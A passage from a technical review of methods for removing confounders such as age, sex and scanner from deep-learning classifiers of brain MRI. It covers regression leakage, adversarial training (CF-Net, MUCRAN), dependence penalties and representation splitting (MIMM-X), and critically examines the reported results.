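For this reason, residualising suits measurements such as regional volumes and cortical thickness better than raw scans. The brightness at a single point drops sharply when a growing ventricle reaches it, rather than changing smoothly with age, and this happens at different ages in different people. A network that combines thousands of neighbouring points could recover the ventricle's outline and, from it, the person's age. Dukart and colleagues avoided much of this problem by aligning the brains, separating out the grey matter and blurring the result before fitting their lines.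 Researchers could instead residualise the network's representation, but it changes at every step of training, so they would have to refit the slopes each time.

### When the correction leaks the confounder

Regression can even put information about the confounder into measurements that contained almost none. Consider a yes-or-no measurement, such as whether a scan shows a small old stroke, coded as 1 or 0. Suppose that it is present in 50% of the younger people and 52% of the older ones. Regression on age group subtracts each group's average:

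| Age group | Values before correction | Values after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or under | 0 or 1 | −0.50 or 0.50 |
| Over 70 | 0 or 1 | −0.52 or 0.48 |

The measurement was nearly useless for guessing someone's age group before the correction, but afterwards each possible value occurs in only one group. A decision tree, which classifies people through a series of yes-or-no questions about their measurements, could therefore identify everyone's age group and, in the 80/20 example, diagnose 80% of people correctly from age alone. A linear classifier could not do this with a single cut-off, because the values of the two groups alternate.

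In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) named this effect confound leakage and tested it on ten public datasets, mostly unrelated to medicine. As an extreme test, they treated the label itself as the confounder and regressed it out. Linear models then predicted less well, as expected, but decision trees improved on eight datasets and small neural networks on seven. With weaker simulated confounders, leakage appeared possible in five of the ten datasets.

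Rounded measurements can cause the same problem as yes-or-no measurements. So can measurements with skewed distributions, because subtracting an average may move one group's values into a gap between the other group's. The risk grows with the number of measurements. Volumes and thicknesses recorded to many decimal places should be safer than lesion counts or visual ratings, but they are still at risk if their distributions are skewed.

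The clinical example in *Confound-leakage* used speech recordings, not brain scans. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, distinguished people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from controls with an AUROC of 71%. After regression removed the effects of age, sex, education and a depression score, the AUROC rose to 86%. When regression removed only the effect of the depression score, the AUROC rose to 91%.

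To find out why, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each speech measurement among the participants, breaking its link to the person. Regressing the depression score out of the shuffled measurements still gave an AUROC of 84%, which could only have come from the score itself. Fitting the regression only to healthy people did not prevent this leak, as the AUROC still rose to 83% with the real measurements and 79% with the shuffled ones. The depression score's correlation with the diagnosis was 0.61, about the same as the 0.6 between age group and diagnosis in the 80/20 example.

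A rise in accuracy after removing a confounder is therefore a warning of leakage, though it can also mean that the confounder was hiding a real signal. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, another study of speech, found that predictions improved slightly after removing sex, age and education, and inferred that the three had leaked into the data. The difference was small, so this inference is less secure than one based on shuffled data. Shuffling can also miss leakage, as it did in one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, and they know of no test that can rule it out.

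### Choosing which confounders to correct

Researchers can check whether a variable is related to both the diagnosis and the scan. Snoek and colleagues predicted sex from brain size alone, then measured how strongly brain size correlated with each point in the images. The same checks can reveal confounders other than age and sex, such as scanner, site, education or head motion.

A strong correlation does not settle whether to correct for a variable. If patients and controls were scanned on different scanners, the scanner difference is unrelated to the disease, and removing it loses little of interest. Head motion is harder to judge. People with Parkinson's may move more because they are ill, so correcting for motion could also remove signs of how severe their disease is. The more a variable's biology overlaps with the disease's, the harder it is to say what the corrected measurements represent.

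Correcting for a consequence of the disease is usually a mistake. Memory scores differ greatly between dementia patients and controls and correlate with the size of the hippocampus, so subtracting their effect from the brain measurements would remove much of the effect of dementia. Correcting for a consequence can also create false associations. Suppose dementia and heart disease both lead to hospital admission. Among people in hospital, those without dementia are then more likely to have heart disease, even if the two are unrelated in the population. Matching patients and controls on admission would build this association into the training data.

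Correcting for every available variable by default is also risky. With three age bands, two sexes and ten sites, rebalancing needs both patients and controls in each of 60 combinations, and a dataset with 100 patients would have none in many of them. Residualising can handle more variables at once, but each added slope makes the estimates less certain.

Which variables to correct for also depends on the classifier's purpose. Tochadse and colleagues corrected for sex but kept medication and other psychiatric diagnoses as predictors, because these could help predict how a patient will respond to therapy. Researchers studying how obsessive-compulsive disorder itself affects the brain might have to treat both as confounders.

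## Adversarial training against the confounder

Adversarial training changes how the network learns without altering the data. Alongside the disease classifier, researchers train a second network to predict age or sex from the encoder's representation, and they adjust the encoder so that this prediction fails. Because the second network keeps learning as the representation changes, the method works on raw scans, where regression struggles. It also lets researchers keep participants whom matching would exclude.

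The idea comes from domain adaptation, which aims to make a network trained on one kind of data work on another. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) described the main device, the gradient reversal layer. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues added theory and tested the method on product reviews and photographs. A second network had to recognise which of two datasets an example came from. Brain-imaging researchers had this network predict age, sex or scanner instead.

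### One training step

The network has an encoder and a disease predictor, like any other classifier, plus a confounder predictor that estimates age or sex. The objective combines the errors, or losses, of the two predictors:

L = L<sub>disease</sub> − λ L<sub>confounder</sub>

Training adjusts the encoder and the disease predictor to minimize L, while adjusting the confounder predictor to minimize L<sub>confounder</sub>, which increases L. The parameter λ sets the weight given to hiding the confounder relative to diagnosing the disease.

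In each step, a batch of scans passes through the encoder and both predictors. The software then calculates how a small change in each weight would change the two losses, and updates the weights θ of the three parts:

θ<sub>disease</sub> ← θ<sub>disease</sub> − μ ∂L<sub>disease</sub>/∂θ<sub>disease</sub>

θ<sub>confounder</sub> ← θ<sub>confounder</sub> − μλ ∂L<sub>confounder</sub>/∂θ<sub>confounder</sub>

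θ<sub>encoder</sub> ← θ<sub>encoder</sub> − μ (∂L<sub>disease</sub>/∂θ<sub>encoder</sub> − λ ∂L<sub>confounder</sub>/∂θ<sub>encoder</sub>)

μ is the step size. The minus sign inside the last bracket makes the training adversarial. With a plus sign, the encoder would learn to encode information about age as well as disease. Ordinary training software adds the two terms, so Ganin and colleagues placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the confounder predictor. This layer passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back.

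Suppose that slightly raising one number in the representation would lower the disease loss at a rate of 0.2 and the age loss at a rate of 0.5. The combined gradient for that number is −0.2 + 0.5λ. If λ is 0.1, the gradient is negative and training raises the number. If λ is 1, the gradient is positive and training lowers the number, even though raising it would help with the diagnosis. A large λ can therefore remove signs of disease that overlap with signs of age.

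If the confounder predictor were always optimal, its cross-entropy loss for sex or age group would equal H(A | Z), the uncertainty about A that remains once Z is known. The encoder can raise this loss to at most H(A), the uncertainty about A without any scan, and reaches that limit only when Z and A are independent. Ideally, training therefore produces marginal invariance if the confounder predictor trains on everyone, or invariance within one diagnosis if it trains only on people with that diagnosis.

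Real training only approximates this. The theory of Ganin and colleagues also requires the confounder predictor to be able to learn every rule that the disease predictor can learn. Otherwise, the disease predictor could use information about age that the confounder predictor cannot detect.

### Why a large error is not ignorance

For a continuous confounder such as age, the obvious loss is the squared error of the predicted age. But a large squared error does not mean that the representation hides age. Take two people, aged 50 and 80:

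| Guess for the 50-year-old | Guess for the 80-year-old | Average squared error | Squared correlation with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| 80 | 50 | 900 | 1 |
| 150 | 180 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 65 | 65 | 225 | 0 (by convention) |

If two people are 50 and 80, guessing 80 and 50 gives four times the squared error of guessing 65 for both, but anyone who swaps the guesses recovers the exact ages. Adding 100 years to the correct ages gives an even larger error, and subtracting 100 recovers them. An encoder trained to maximise squared error can therefore do better by producing swapped or shifted guesses than by producing a guess of 65 for both, which is the only one of the three that hides age.

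Fully retraining the confounder predictor after every change to the encoder would prevent this. The predictor would learn to swap the answers back, and its error would never need to exceed 225, because it could predict 65 every time. In practice, both networks change in small steps, and the predictor can lag behind.

The same thing can happen when the confounder is categorical. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, tried gradient reversal on scans from two scanners. After training, the scanner predictor was right only 7.2% of the time. Reversing every answer would have made it right 92.8% of the time, so the representation still contained information about the scanner.

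### Correlation losses

Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, replaced squared error with a loss based on the correlation between the real age a and the predicted age â:

L<sub>confounder</sub> = −corr²(a, â)

The squared correlation is 1 for the first three rows of the table, so the encoder gains nothing by swapping or shifting the predictions. The software calculates the correlation over a batch of scans because it describes a group, not one person.

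Adeli and colleagues compared the two losses on the HIV data that Zhao and colleagues later used. Balanced accuracy was 64.8% with squared error and 74.2% with correlation. They also measured the squared distance correlation between the representation and the controls' ages, which is zero only if the two are independent. It was 0.21 for an ordinary network, 0.22 with the squared-error loss and 0.05 with the correlation loss.

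They also proved what a perfect score on this loss would guarantee. Suppose that the confounder predictor can learn any function of the representation. One such function is E[A | Z], the average age of people with representation Z, and it satisfies

Cov(A, E[A | Z]) = Var(E[A | Z]).

If no function of Z correlates with age, this variance must be zero, so the average age is the same for every value of Z. Adeli and colleagues call this mean independence. It rules out both linear and nonlinear relationships between Z and average age, but it is weaker than marginal invariance because it concerns only the average.

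A representation can contain information about age even if no prediction made from it correlates with age. For example, it might sort people into two groups, one where everyone is 65 and one where half are 50 and half are 80. The group shows whether someone is 65, but the average age is 65 in both groups, so no prediction based on the group can correlate with age. This cannot happen with sex coded as 0 or 1, because the average is the share of one sex and determines the whole distribution.

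This leak could matter in the HIV data. The controls' ages had a standard deviation of 17 years, compared with 8.3 for the patients, so evidence that someone was very young or very old would also be evidence that they were a control. Adeli and colleagues suggest that the controls' wider age range made the ordinary network label too many people as controls.

The simulation by Adeli and colleagues leaves some doubt about how much of the confounder's influence their method removed. It used 1,024 artificial images, each containing a real cue and a confounder. The strength of each was spread evenly from 1 to 4 in one group and from 3 to 6 in the other. Adeli and colleagues put the best possible accuracy without the confounder at 90%, and their network came close to that on the training images. But a third of each group falls in the overlap between 3 and 4, where the real cue can't distinguish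 the groups, so that cue alone allows only about 83%. The network's additional accuracy must have come from the confounder or from memorising training images.

### Confusion losses

Dinsdale and colleagues solved the same problem by training the encoder to make the confounder predictor undecided. If the predictor gives probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>K</sub> for K categories, the confusion loss for one scan is

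L<sub>confusion</sub> = −(1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub>.

The confusion loss is smallest when the confounder predictor gives every class the same probability. For sex, an answer of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and an answer of 99% gives a loss of 2.31, whether it is right or wrong. Training alternates between three tasks: improving the main prediction, improving the confounder predictor, and adjusting the encoder to lower the confusion loss. Dinsdale and colleagues first trained the confounder predictor until it worked well, because equal probabilities from a poor predictor would be little evidence that the encoder had removed the confounder.

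Equal probabilities are the right target only if the categories are equally common. If 80% of the participants were women, a predictor with no information about a person should assign a probability of 80% to female and 20% to male.

Their main task was to predict the age of healthy people, with sex as the confounder. Accuracy at recognising sex from the representation fell from 96% to 54%, and the age predictions did not get significantly worse. They then reversed the roles, removing age information from a network that recognised sex. To do this, they divided age into one-year categories and spread each person's label over the neighbouring years, so that predicting 65 for someone aged 66 counted as nearly right.

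Accuracy for sex fell only from 96.3% to 95.9%, while the average age error rose from 3.3 to 17.5 years in UK Biobank and from 4.1 to 22.9 years in OASIS. As the example of the 50- and 80-year-olds shows, these large errors are not strong evidence that age information was removed. Always guessing the average age in UK Biobank would give an error of only about six or seven years. The predicted probabilities were nearly flat when averaged over everyone, but an average can be flat even when individual predictions are not. The correlation between real and predicted ages would have been more informative.

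### Why CF-Net learns age from controls only

Zhao and colleagues used the correlation loss in CF-Net, short for confounder-free neural network, which became the model for later work on brain MRI. An encoder with four convolutional layers reduces each scan to 4,096 numbers, and both predictors are small networks. Each training step has three parts:

1. Update the encoder and the disease predictor on a batch of patients and controls.
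2. Hold the encoder fixed and train the confounder predictor to predict age in a batch of controls.
3. Hold the confounder predictor fixed and adjust the encoder to reduce the correlation between real and predicted age in controls.

The 80/20 example shows why the last two parts exclude patients. In the full training set, the disease marker is present in 62% of people over 70 and 38% of younger people, so a confounder predictor trained on everyone would use it to predict age, and the encoder would have to weaken the marker. Among controls, the marker is present in 30% of both age groups, so the encoder can keep it.

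A second reason is that HIV speeds up brain ageing, so some signs of ageing in patients are signs of the disease. Controls show only normal ageing, which is also why residualising estimates its age slopes from them. CF-Net is therefore trained to hide age among controls but not among patients.

Zhao and colleagues tested CF-Net and an ordinary network by fivefold cross-validation. Without retraining, they then examined the results for 122 patients and 122 controls of similar age, and split this group at age 50.4.

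| Test group | Balanced accuracy, ordinary network | Balanced accuracy, CF-Net | Recall, ordinary network | Recall, CF-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 71.6% | 74.1% | 59.8% | 75.4% |
| Age-matched | 68.4% | 74.2% | 52.5% | 75.4% |
| Age-matched, younger | 59.7% | 69.0% | 36.3% | 62.7% |
| Age-matched, older | 75.3% | 82.4% | 65.7% | 76.4% |

The ordinary network missed nearly two thirds of the younger patients, as expected if it associated youth with health. CF-Net missed just over a third. The difference between the networks was significant in the age-matched group (p = 0.035) and its younger half (p = 0.045), but not in the full group (p = 0.068) or the older half (p = 0.36).

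Part of the improvement came from CF-Net labelling more people as infected. Judging from the figures for the age-matched group, specificity fell from about 84% to 73%, so CF-Net found more patients but also produced more false positives. In the earlier experiment by Adeli and colleagues on the same scans, overall AUROC was 80.9% with the correlation loss and 80.8% without it, but that comparison favours the ordinary network, which could use age to rank people. In the older half of the matched group, recall and specificity both rose with CF-Net, which a lower threshold alone cannot explain.

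Zhao and colleagues also retrained the age predictor from scratch to test whether it could still recover age. Among controls, the correlation between predicted and real age was 0.12 for CF-Net, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary network. Maps of the areas that influenced the diagnosis showed that the ordinary network relied on areas near the ventricles and in the cerebellum, which change with age, while CF-Net relied more on the strips of cortex that handle movement and touch, areas that earlier studies had linked to HIV.

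These checks do not rule out leakage through a difference in the spread of ages. Zhao and colleagues used a t-test to confirm that the groups were matched in age, but a t-test compares only the averages. The standard deviations differed, at 8.4 years for the patients and 11.5 for the controls.

### Choosing the group for the confounder predictor

In their second experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to recognise sex from the brain scans of 334 boys and 340 girls aged 12 to 21, with stage of puberty as the confounder. The girls were further through puberty, with an average score of 3.41 against the boys' 2.86. With a disease classifier, the healthy group is the obvious one for training the confounder predictor on normal ageing. This experiment had no such group, so the predictor could be trained on boys, girls or both.

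| Network | Everyone | Matched for puberty | Puberty score below 3.2 | Puberty score above 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% | 90.6% |
| CF-Net, both sexes | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% | 87.3% |
| CF-Net, girls only | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| CF-Net, boys only | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 93.0% |

All the figures are balanced accuracies. Only the version that used boys beat the ordinary network on the matched group, and its gain was significant only among adolescents at an earlier stage of puberty. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the boys' scores covering the full range, whereas few girls had low scores. For a dementia classifier, this means the controls must cover the patients' ages, as they must for residualising.

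Accuracy on the whole group fell in all three versions, as expected if the ordinary network had used puberty as a shortcut. A researcher who compared the networks only by this accuracy would have chosen the most confounded one.

The third experiment estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, with sex as the confounder because the boys were older. There was no single diagnosis to hold constant, so Zhao and colleagues trained the confounder predictor on a sample in which boys and girls had the same ages. The average error fell to 11.2 months, from 13.8 with an ordinary network. When the confounder predictor trained on all the children, the error was about the same as the ordinary network's.

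Dinsdale and colleagues also found that the choice of people matters. They built a training set in which 80% of people below the median age were women and 80% of those above it were men, then tried to remove information about sex and scanner from a network that predicts age.

| Removal of sex trained on | Age error, UK Biobank | Accuracy for sex | Accuracy for scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ordinary training) | 3.5 years | 95% | 100% |
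| Everyone | 5.3 years | 65% | 100% |
| Subset with sex balanced at each age | 3.5 years | 54% | 52% |

When the adversarial part of training used everyone's scans, training became unstable after about five passes through the data, before the network had lost either kind of information. With the balanced subset, the network lost nearly all of both kinds and still predicted age as well as before. Age prediction was still trained on everyone's scans, so the balancing did not reduce the data for learning age.

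A balanced subset requires people of both sexes at each age, just as CF-Net requires patients and controls whose ages overlap. Zhao and colleagues warn that if every patient is older than every control, no method is guaranteed to remove the bias using the data alone. They tested only one known confounder at a time.

### Eleven confounders in hospital scans

Routine hospital scans have many confounders. *Construction of a confounder-free clinical MRI dataset* (Leming, Das and Im, 2022) used data from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, to show that confounders could make a disease classifier look more accurate than it was. Matching on confounders could correct this, but each additional confounder left fewer scans to train on.

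The same researchers therefore turned to adversarial training. In *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* (2023), Leming, Das and Im trained a network called MUCRAN on 17,076 T1-weighted scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. The 11 confounders included age, sex, marital status, religion and four scanner settings. In early tests, extending CF-Net to several confounders often led to mode collapse, a failure in which a network produces nearly the same output for different inputs.

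MUCRAN has one network that predicts both the diagnosis and the confounders, and it learns from their true values. The encoder then trains with the true diagnosis but the same false value of each confounder for every patient, as if all the patients were the same age and sex. This trains the encoder toward a fixed target rather than toward the largest possible error. After training, the AUROC for every confounder was within 10% of chance. These figures appear to come from the predictor used in training, not from a new probe.

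Leming and colleagues trained ten copies of each network and averaged their predictions. They reported accuracy in classifying Alzheimer's both on all the scans and on those where the averaged prediction had at least 90% confidence. The table shows the results for people over 55, with patients and controls matched for age.

| Network | Accuracy, all scans | Accuracy, scans with near-unanimous answers | Number of near-unanimous answers |
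|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% | 68.4% | 1,238 |
| Trained to predict the confounders too | 56.8% | 62.0% | 1,475 |
| MUCRAN | 57.9% | 79.2% | 706 |

MUCRAN was no more accurate than the ordinary network on the full set of 3,948 scans. Its advantage of almost 11 points appears only when each method is scored on the scans it selected, and MUCRAN selected far fewer. A fair comparison would have scored the ordinary network on the 706 scans it was most certain about, the same number MUCRAN selected. The selected scans may also contain unequal numbers of patients and controls, which would change the accuracy achievable by guessing.

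Zhao and colleagues suggest measuring confounding by the drop in accuracy from the whole test set to a matched one. Without selection, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 57.9% for the ordinary network and from 73.6% to 57.9% for MUCRAN. This drop is not a pure measure of confounding, because the two sets may differ in their share of patients as well as in age, but it gives no sign that MUCRAN depended less on age.

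Poor labels may have limited all three networks. Leming and colleagues identified patients mainly from prescriptions for dementia drugs, because diagnostic codes were incomplete. When they trained the networks to recognise sex, which hospitals record more reliably, MUCRAN classified 85.7% of all scans correctly and the ordinary network 81.7%. But the network trained to predict the confounders, without hiding them, reached 85.3%, so removing the confounders can explain little of MUCRAN's gain.

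*Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset* (Leming and Im, 2025) extended the approach to distinguishing types of dementia from up to 14 images per patient. Leming and Im trained on 183,018 images from Massachusetts General Hospital. Adversarial training made each image's representation resemble that of the most common category, so that, for example, PET scans were represented like MRI scans and women's brains like men's. They also trained on age-matched batches, but gave the classifier each patient's actual age so that it could use age as a risk factor without inferring it from the scan.

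The AUROC for the dementia-related diagnoses was between 82% and 94% on images from other hospitals. Age could account for much of this performance, because the test patients with dementia had an average age of 60 and the others 42. Leming and Im therefore trained a second model on age, sex, ethnicity and scan settings alone. Adding the images raised the AUROC by 27.5 points for Lewy body dementia, 22.1 for Pick's disease and 15.4 for vascular dementia. The first two gains were measured on only 26 and 9 test patients.

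These gains show that the images contributed information beyond the recorded confounders, but not whether the adversarial training helped, because Leming and Im did not report results for the network without it. The training may also have hurt performance in some cases. The network did much worse when given only CT or PET scans, which Leming and Im attribute partly to the removal of information about scan type.

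### Removing age and sex from a finished representation

All of these methods train the encoder, which is impossible when a company provides only the encoder's output. In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) worked with such output, 1,408 numbers that a pretrained network calculates from a chest CT scan. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to turn these numbers into 500 new ones. They also trained a confounder predictor to identify age and sex from the new numbers, and trained the autoencoder's encoder to prevent accurate predictions.

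Zheng and colleagues used scans from a lung cancer screening trial and tested their method on 2,199 patients aged 55 to 74. With linear probes, the AUROC for sex fell from 99.9% to 66.9%, and the average age error rose from 2.7 to 4.2 years. If ages were spread evenly over that range, always guessing the middle would give an error of about five years. Sex could still be partly predicted even with a linear probe, although they describe the information as eliminated. For age, they used the squared-error loss that Adeli and colleagues had warned against.

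Accuracy at predicting lung cancer stayed at 98.6% for cancer within one year and 97.7% within two. Few people in a screening trial have cancer, so a program that always predicted "no cancer" would probably score about as well. The AUROC rose slightly, which is better evidence that the new numbers still contain information about cancer. The differences in sensitivity between the sexes and between age groups also shrank.

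Zheng and colleagues then reversed a growing share of the cancer labels for one sex in the training data, leaving the other sex's labels correct. A classifier that can recognise sex can learn opposite rules for men and women from such data. The difference in sensitivity between the sexes approached 100 percentage points with the original numbers but never exceeded 4.6 points with the new ones. The linear classifier evidently could make little use of the remaining information about sex, although a small difference could also mean that it was equally wrong for men and women.

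## Splitting the representation into disease and metadata parts

Adversarial training tries to delete information about age and sex. Latent splitting keeps the information but moves it to a part of the representation that the disease classifier does not use. The encoder turns a scan into two lists of numbers, a disease part z<sub>D</sub> and a metadata part z<sub>M</sub>. One small network, called a head, predicts the diagnosis from z<sub>D</sub>, and another predicts age or sex from z<sub>M</sub>. Training minimises

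L = L<sub>disease</sub>(z<sub>D</sub>) + L<sub>metadata</sub>(z<sub>M</sub>) + λ D(z<sub>D</sub>, z<sub>M</sub>).

D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other across a batch of scans, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Müller and Berens compared several choices of D, representing each part with just two numbers.

Without the metadata head, the encoder could make z<sub>M</sub> identical for everyone, which would bring the penalty to zero but leave all the information about age in z<sub>D</sub>. If z<sub>M</sub> determines a person's age exactly and is independent of z<sub>D</sub>, then z<sub>D</sub> cannot contain any information about age.

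In practice, networks predict age with an error of several years, so the disease part can still contain information about age. Suppose two brain measurements, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub>, each equal age plus independent noise that varies as much as age does. The encoder could put m<sub>1</sub> in the metadata part and m<sub>2</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>/2 in the disease part. If everything is normally distributed, the two parts are independent, yet the disease part still has a correlation of 0.41 with age. Making the parts independent removes all age information from the disease part only if z<sub>M</sub> captures all the age information in the scan.

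### Three measures of dependence

Ordinary correlation would be a poor choice for D because it can miss curved relationships. If x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and y = x², then x determines y completely, but their correlation is 0.

Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, proposed a measure that detects such cases. Distance correlation is high when people who are far apart in one part of the representation are also far apart in the other. Let a<sub>kl</sub> be the distance between the disease parts of scans k and l. Subtract the average of row k and the average of column l, then add the overall average:

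A<sub>kl</sub> = a<sub>kl</sub> − ā<sub>k·</sub> − ā<sub>·l</sub> + ā<sub>··</sub>

The same steps turn the distances between the metadata parts into B<sub>kl</sub>. The distance correlation is the square root of

Σ A<sub>kl</sub>B<sub>kl</sub> / √(Σ A<sub>kl</sub>² × Σ B<sub>kl</sub>²).

For the three points of the example, the centred distances, multiplied by 9 to avoid fractions, are:

| | A: to x = −1 | A: to x = 0 | A: to x = 1 | B: to y = 1 | B: to y = 0 | B: to y = 1 |
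|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1, y = 1 | −10 | 2 | 8 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| x = 0, y = 0 | 2 | −4 | 2 | 4 | −8 | 4 |
| x = 1, y = 1 | 8 | 2 | −10 | −2 | 4 | −2 |

The products of matching entries add up to 72, the squares of A's entries to 360, and the squares of B's entries to 144. The ratio is 72 / √(360 × 144) = 0.316, and the square root of that ratio is about 0.56.

Székely and colleagues proved that distance correlation is zero only if the variables are independent, but the proof applies to whole populations, not batches. With two scans, the formula always gives 1, and in small batches it gives values well above zero even when the parts are independent. A low value also does not rule out a usable cue, because distances combine all the numbers in a part. A number that reveals sex but varies little hardly affects the distances, yet the disease head could give it a large weight.

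Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(z<sub>D</sub>; z<sub>M</sub>) = E[log p(z<sub>D</sub>, z<sub>M</sub>) / (p(z<sub>D</sub>) p(z<sub>M</sub>))]

It too is zero only for independent parts. For x and x², it is 0.64 with natural logarithms, which is all of the uncertainty about y. But nobody knows the probability distributions of a network's representations, so researchers estimate it with another network, T. This estimator, called MINE, gives a score to real pairs of parts and to shuffled pairs, in which the metadata part comes from a different scan. The scores provide a lower bound:

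I(z<sub>D</sub>; z<sub>M</sub>) ≥ E<sub>real</sub>[T] − log E<sub>shuffled</sub>[e<sup>T</sup>]

T learns to maximize the right side, while the encoder learns to minimize it. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, point out that reducing a lower bound does not necessarily reduce the mutual information itself. If T gives every pair the same score, the estimate is zero whatever the parts contain. Adversarial training has a similar weakness when the confounder predictor lags behind the encoder. Müller and Berens trained T on extra batches after each encoder update, which reduces the risk but takes more computing time.

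Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions using a kernel k, a function that is large for similar points and small for distant ones:

MMD² = E[k(z<sub>D</sub>, z<sub>D</sub>′)] + E[k(z<sub>M</sub>, z<sub>M</sub>′)] − 2E[k(z<sub>D</sub>, z<sub>M</sub>′)]

The prime marks the representation of a different person. With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Müller and Berens used it to compare the disease part with the metadata part, but matching their distributions does not make them independent. If both parts were identical copies of a person's age, the penalty would be zero even though each part would fully determine the other. Two parts that were already independent would still be penalized if their spreads differed.

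When computed on a batch, the formula that Müller and Berens give even produces a slightly better score when one part is a copy of the other than when the parts are independent with the same distribution. Its last term includes each person's disease part paired with their own metadata part, and these pairs are most similar when the parts are copies. This may explain why MMD separated the parts poorly in their benchmark. MMD could test independence if it compared real pairs of parts with shuffled pairs. It could also test marginal invariance by comparing the disease parts of men and women directly.

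### When disease and age are linked

Even with a perfect measure of dependence, making the two parts independent is a problem when diagnosis and age are linked in the training data. In the 80/20 example, if the disease part identified every patient and the metadata part identified everyone over 70, the parts would share 0.19 units of mutual information because most of the patients are over 70. The encoder would have to make at least one part less accurate to make them independent.

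Funke and colleagues showed how this hurts a linear model that had to recover two quantities from noisy measurements. The quantities had a correlation of 0.8 in training and 0 in one of the tests.

| Training objective | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate predictions only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Also make the parts independent | 69.8% | 65.0% |
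| Also make the parts independent given each quantity | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The model trained only for accuracy estimated each quantity as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other quantity's measurement. Adding the other measurement helped only while the two quantities were correlated. Forcing the parts to be independent made the model subtract 0.46 times the other measurement, and it did worse on both tests. The model in the last row used only each quantity's own measurement.

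The equivalent for a disease classifier is to penalise dependence separately among patients and among controls, with the aim of class-conditional invariance. CF-Net applies the same idea by training its age predictor only on controls. Funke and colleagues developed an adversarial version for categorical attributes and tested it on handwritten digits and face photographs, where it was also more robust to changes in correlations. Rebalancing the training data also removes the conflict.

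### Several confounders at once

Real scans differ in age, sex and scanner at the same time. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) splits the representation into one part for the main task and one for each confounder. It penalises a single MINE estimate of the mutual information between the main part and all the confounder parts together. This takes less computation than a separate estimate for each confounder, and can also detect information that appears only when several confounder parts are combined. The penalty allows the confounder parts to depend on one another, which is reasonable if, say, one site scanned more women.

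The brain experiment used a single horizontal slice from each scan. The task was to distinguish people under 51 from people over 57, so age was the target and not a confounder. The confounders were sex and whether the scan came from UK Biobank or the German National Cohort. In the training data, 90% of each age group had the same sex and came from the same dataset. The table shows accuracy on three kinds of test data and how accurately the confounders could be predicted from the part of the representation meant for age.

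| Method | Same links as training | Matched | Reversed | Sex from the age part | Dataset from the age part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split parts, no penalty | 96.3% | 70.2% | 27.2% | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| Distance correlation | 96.2% | 73.4% | 41.7% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| MIMM, one confounder at a time | 74.4% | 58.9% | 45.7% | 40.4% | 41.4% |
| Rebalancing | 91.8% | 87.3% | 81.9% | 47.6% | 48.1% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.6% | 82.8% | 51.8% | 50.0% |

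Without a penalty, the network still took shortcuts despite its separate heads, and it was wrong about nearly three quarters of people in the reversed test. MIMM-X kept almost the same accuracy in all three tests, and its age part revealed almost nothing about sex or dataset. The age part of the older method, MIMM, revealed more about sex than its score suggests, because reversing the sex predictions would have made them correct about 60% of the time.

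MIMM-X had the highest accuracy on the reversed test set, as Fay and colleagues emphasise, but it beat rebalancing there by 0.9 points, or about five of 538 images. On the larger matched set, rebalancing was 4.7 points better. One would expect this if the penalty also removed some genuine signs of age, as the linear model of Funke and colleagues suggests.

Besides the penalty, MIMM-X gives more weight to tasks with a large current error and learns a separate weight for each confounder part. Without these two additions, its accuracy on the matched set was 53.5%, close to guessing. The networks with distance correlation and MIMM lacked them, so their poor results may be weak evidence against their measures of dependence.

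In chest X-rays, MIMM-X and rebalancing again had nearly equal accuracy. When sex and age were both linked to fluid around the lungs, accuracy on the reversed test set was 70.4% for MIMM-X, 70.3% for rebalancing and 42.6% without a penalty. In another experiment, Fay and colleagues created a link only with sex and left age and other lung diseases as they were in the data. On the reversed set, accuracy was 70.2% for MIMM-X and 69.4% for rebalancing.

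Fay and colleagues argue that rebalancing takes more computation than MIMM-X, because oversampling more than tripled the number of training examples in the brain experiment. But MIMM-X also adds computation, since it updates the encoder on only one batch in six and uses the other five to train the estimator. Its advantage should be greatest with many confounders, when there are too few people with rare combinations for rebalancing to work well, but Fay and colleagues tested no more than three confounders.

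### MedIDL

Zhang and colleagues, whose encoder was the example at the beginning, built a system called MedIDL that splits the representation into three parts, one for the disease, one for the covariates (age, sex and site) and one for individual variation. A separate small network produces each part by turning the encoder's 64 numbers into 64 new ones.

The disease part feeds an ordinary classifier. To train the covariate part, MedIDL compares every pair of people in a batch of 32. For sex and for site, the target similarity is 1 if the two people match and 0 if they differ. For age, the target is 1 minus the age difference divided by the age range of the training set. If the training set spans ages 60 to 90, a 60-year-old and a 70-year-old have a target of 0.67.

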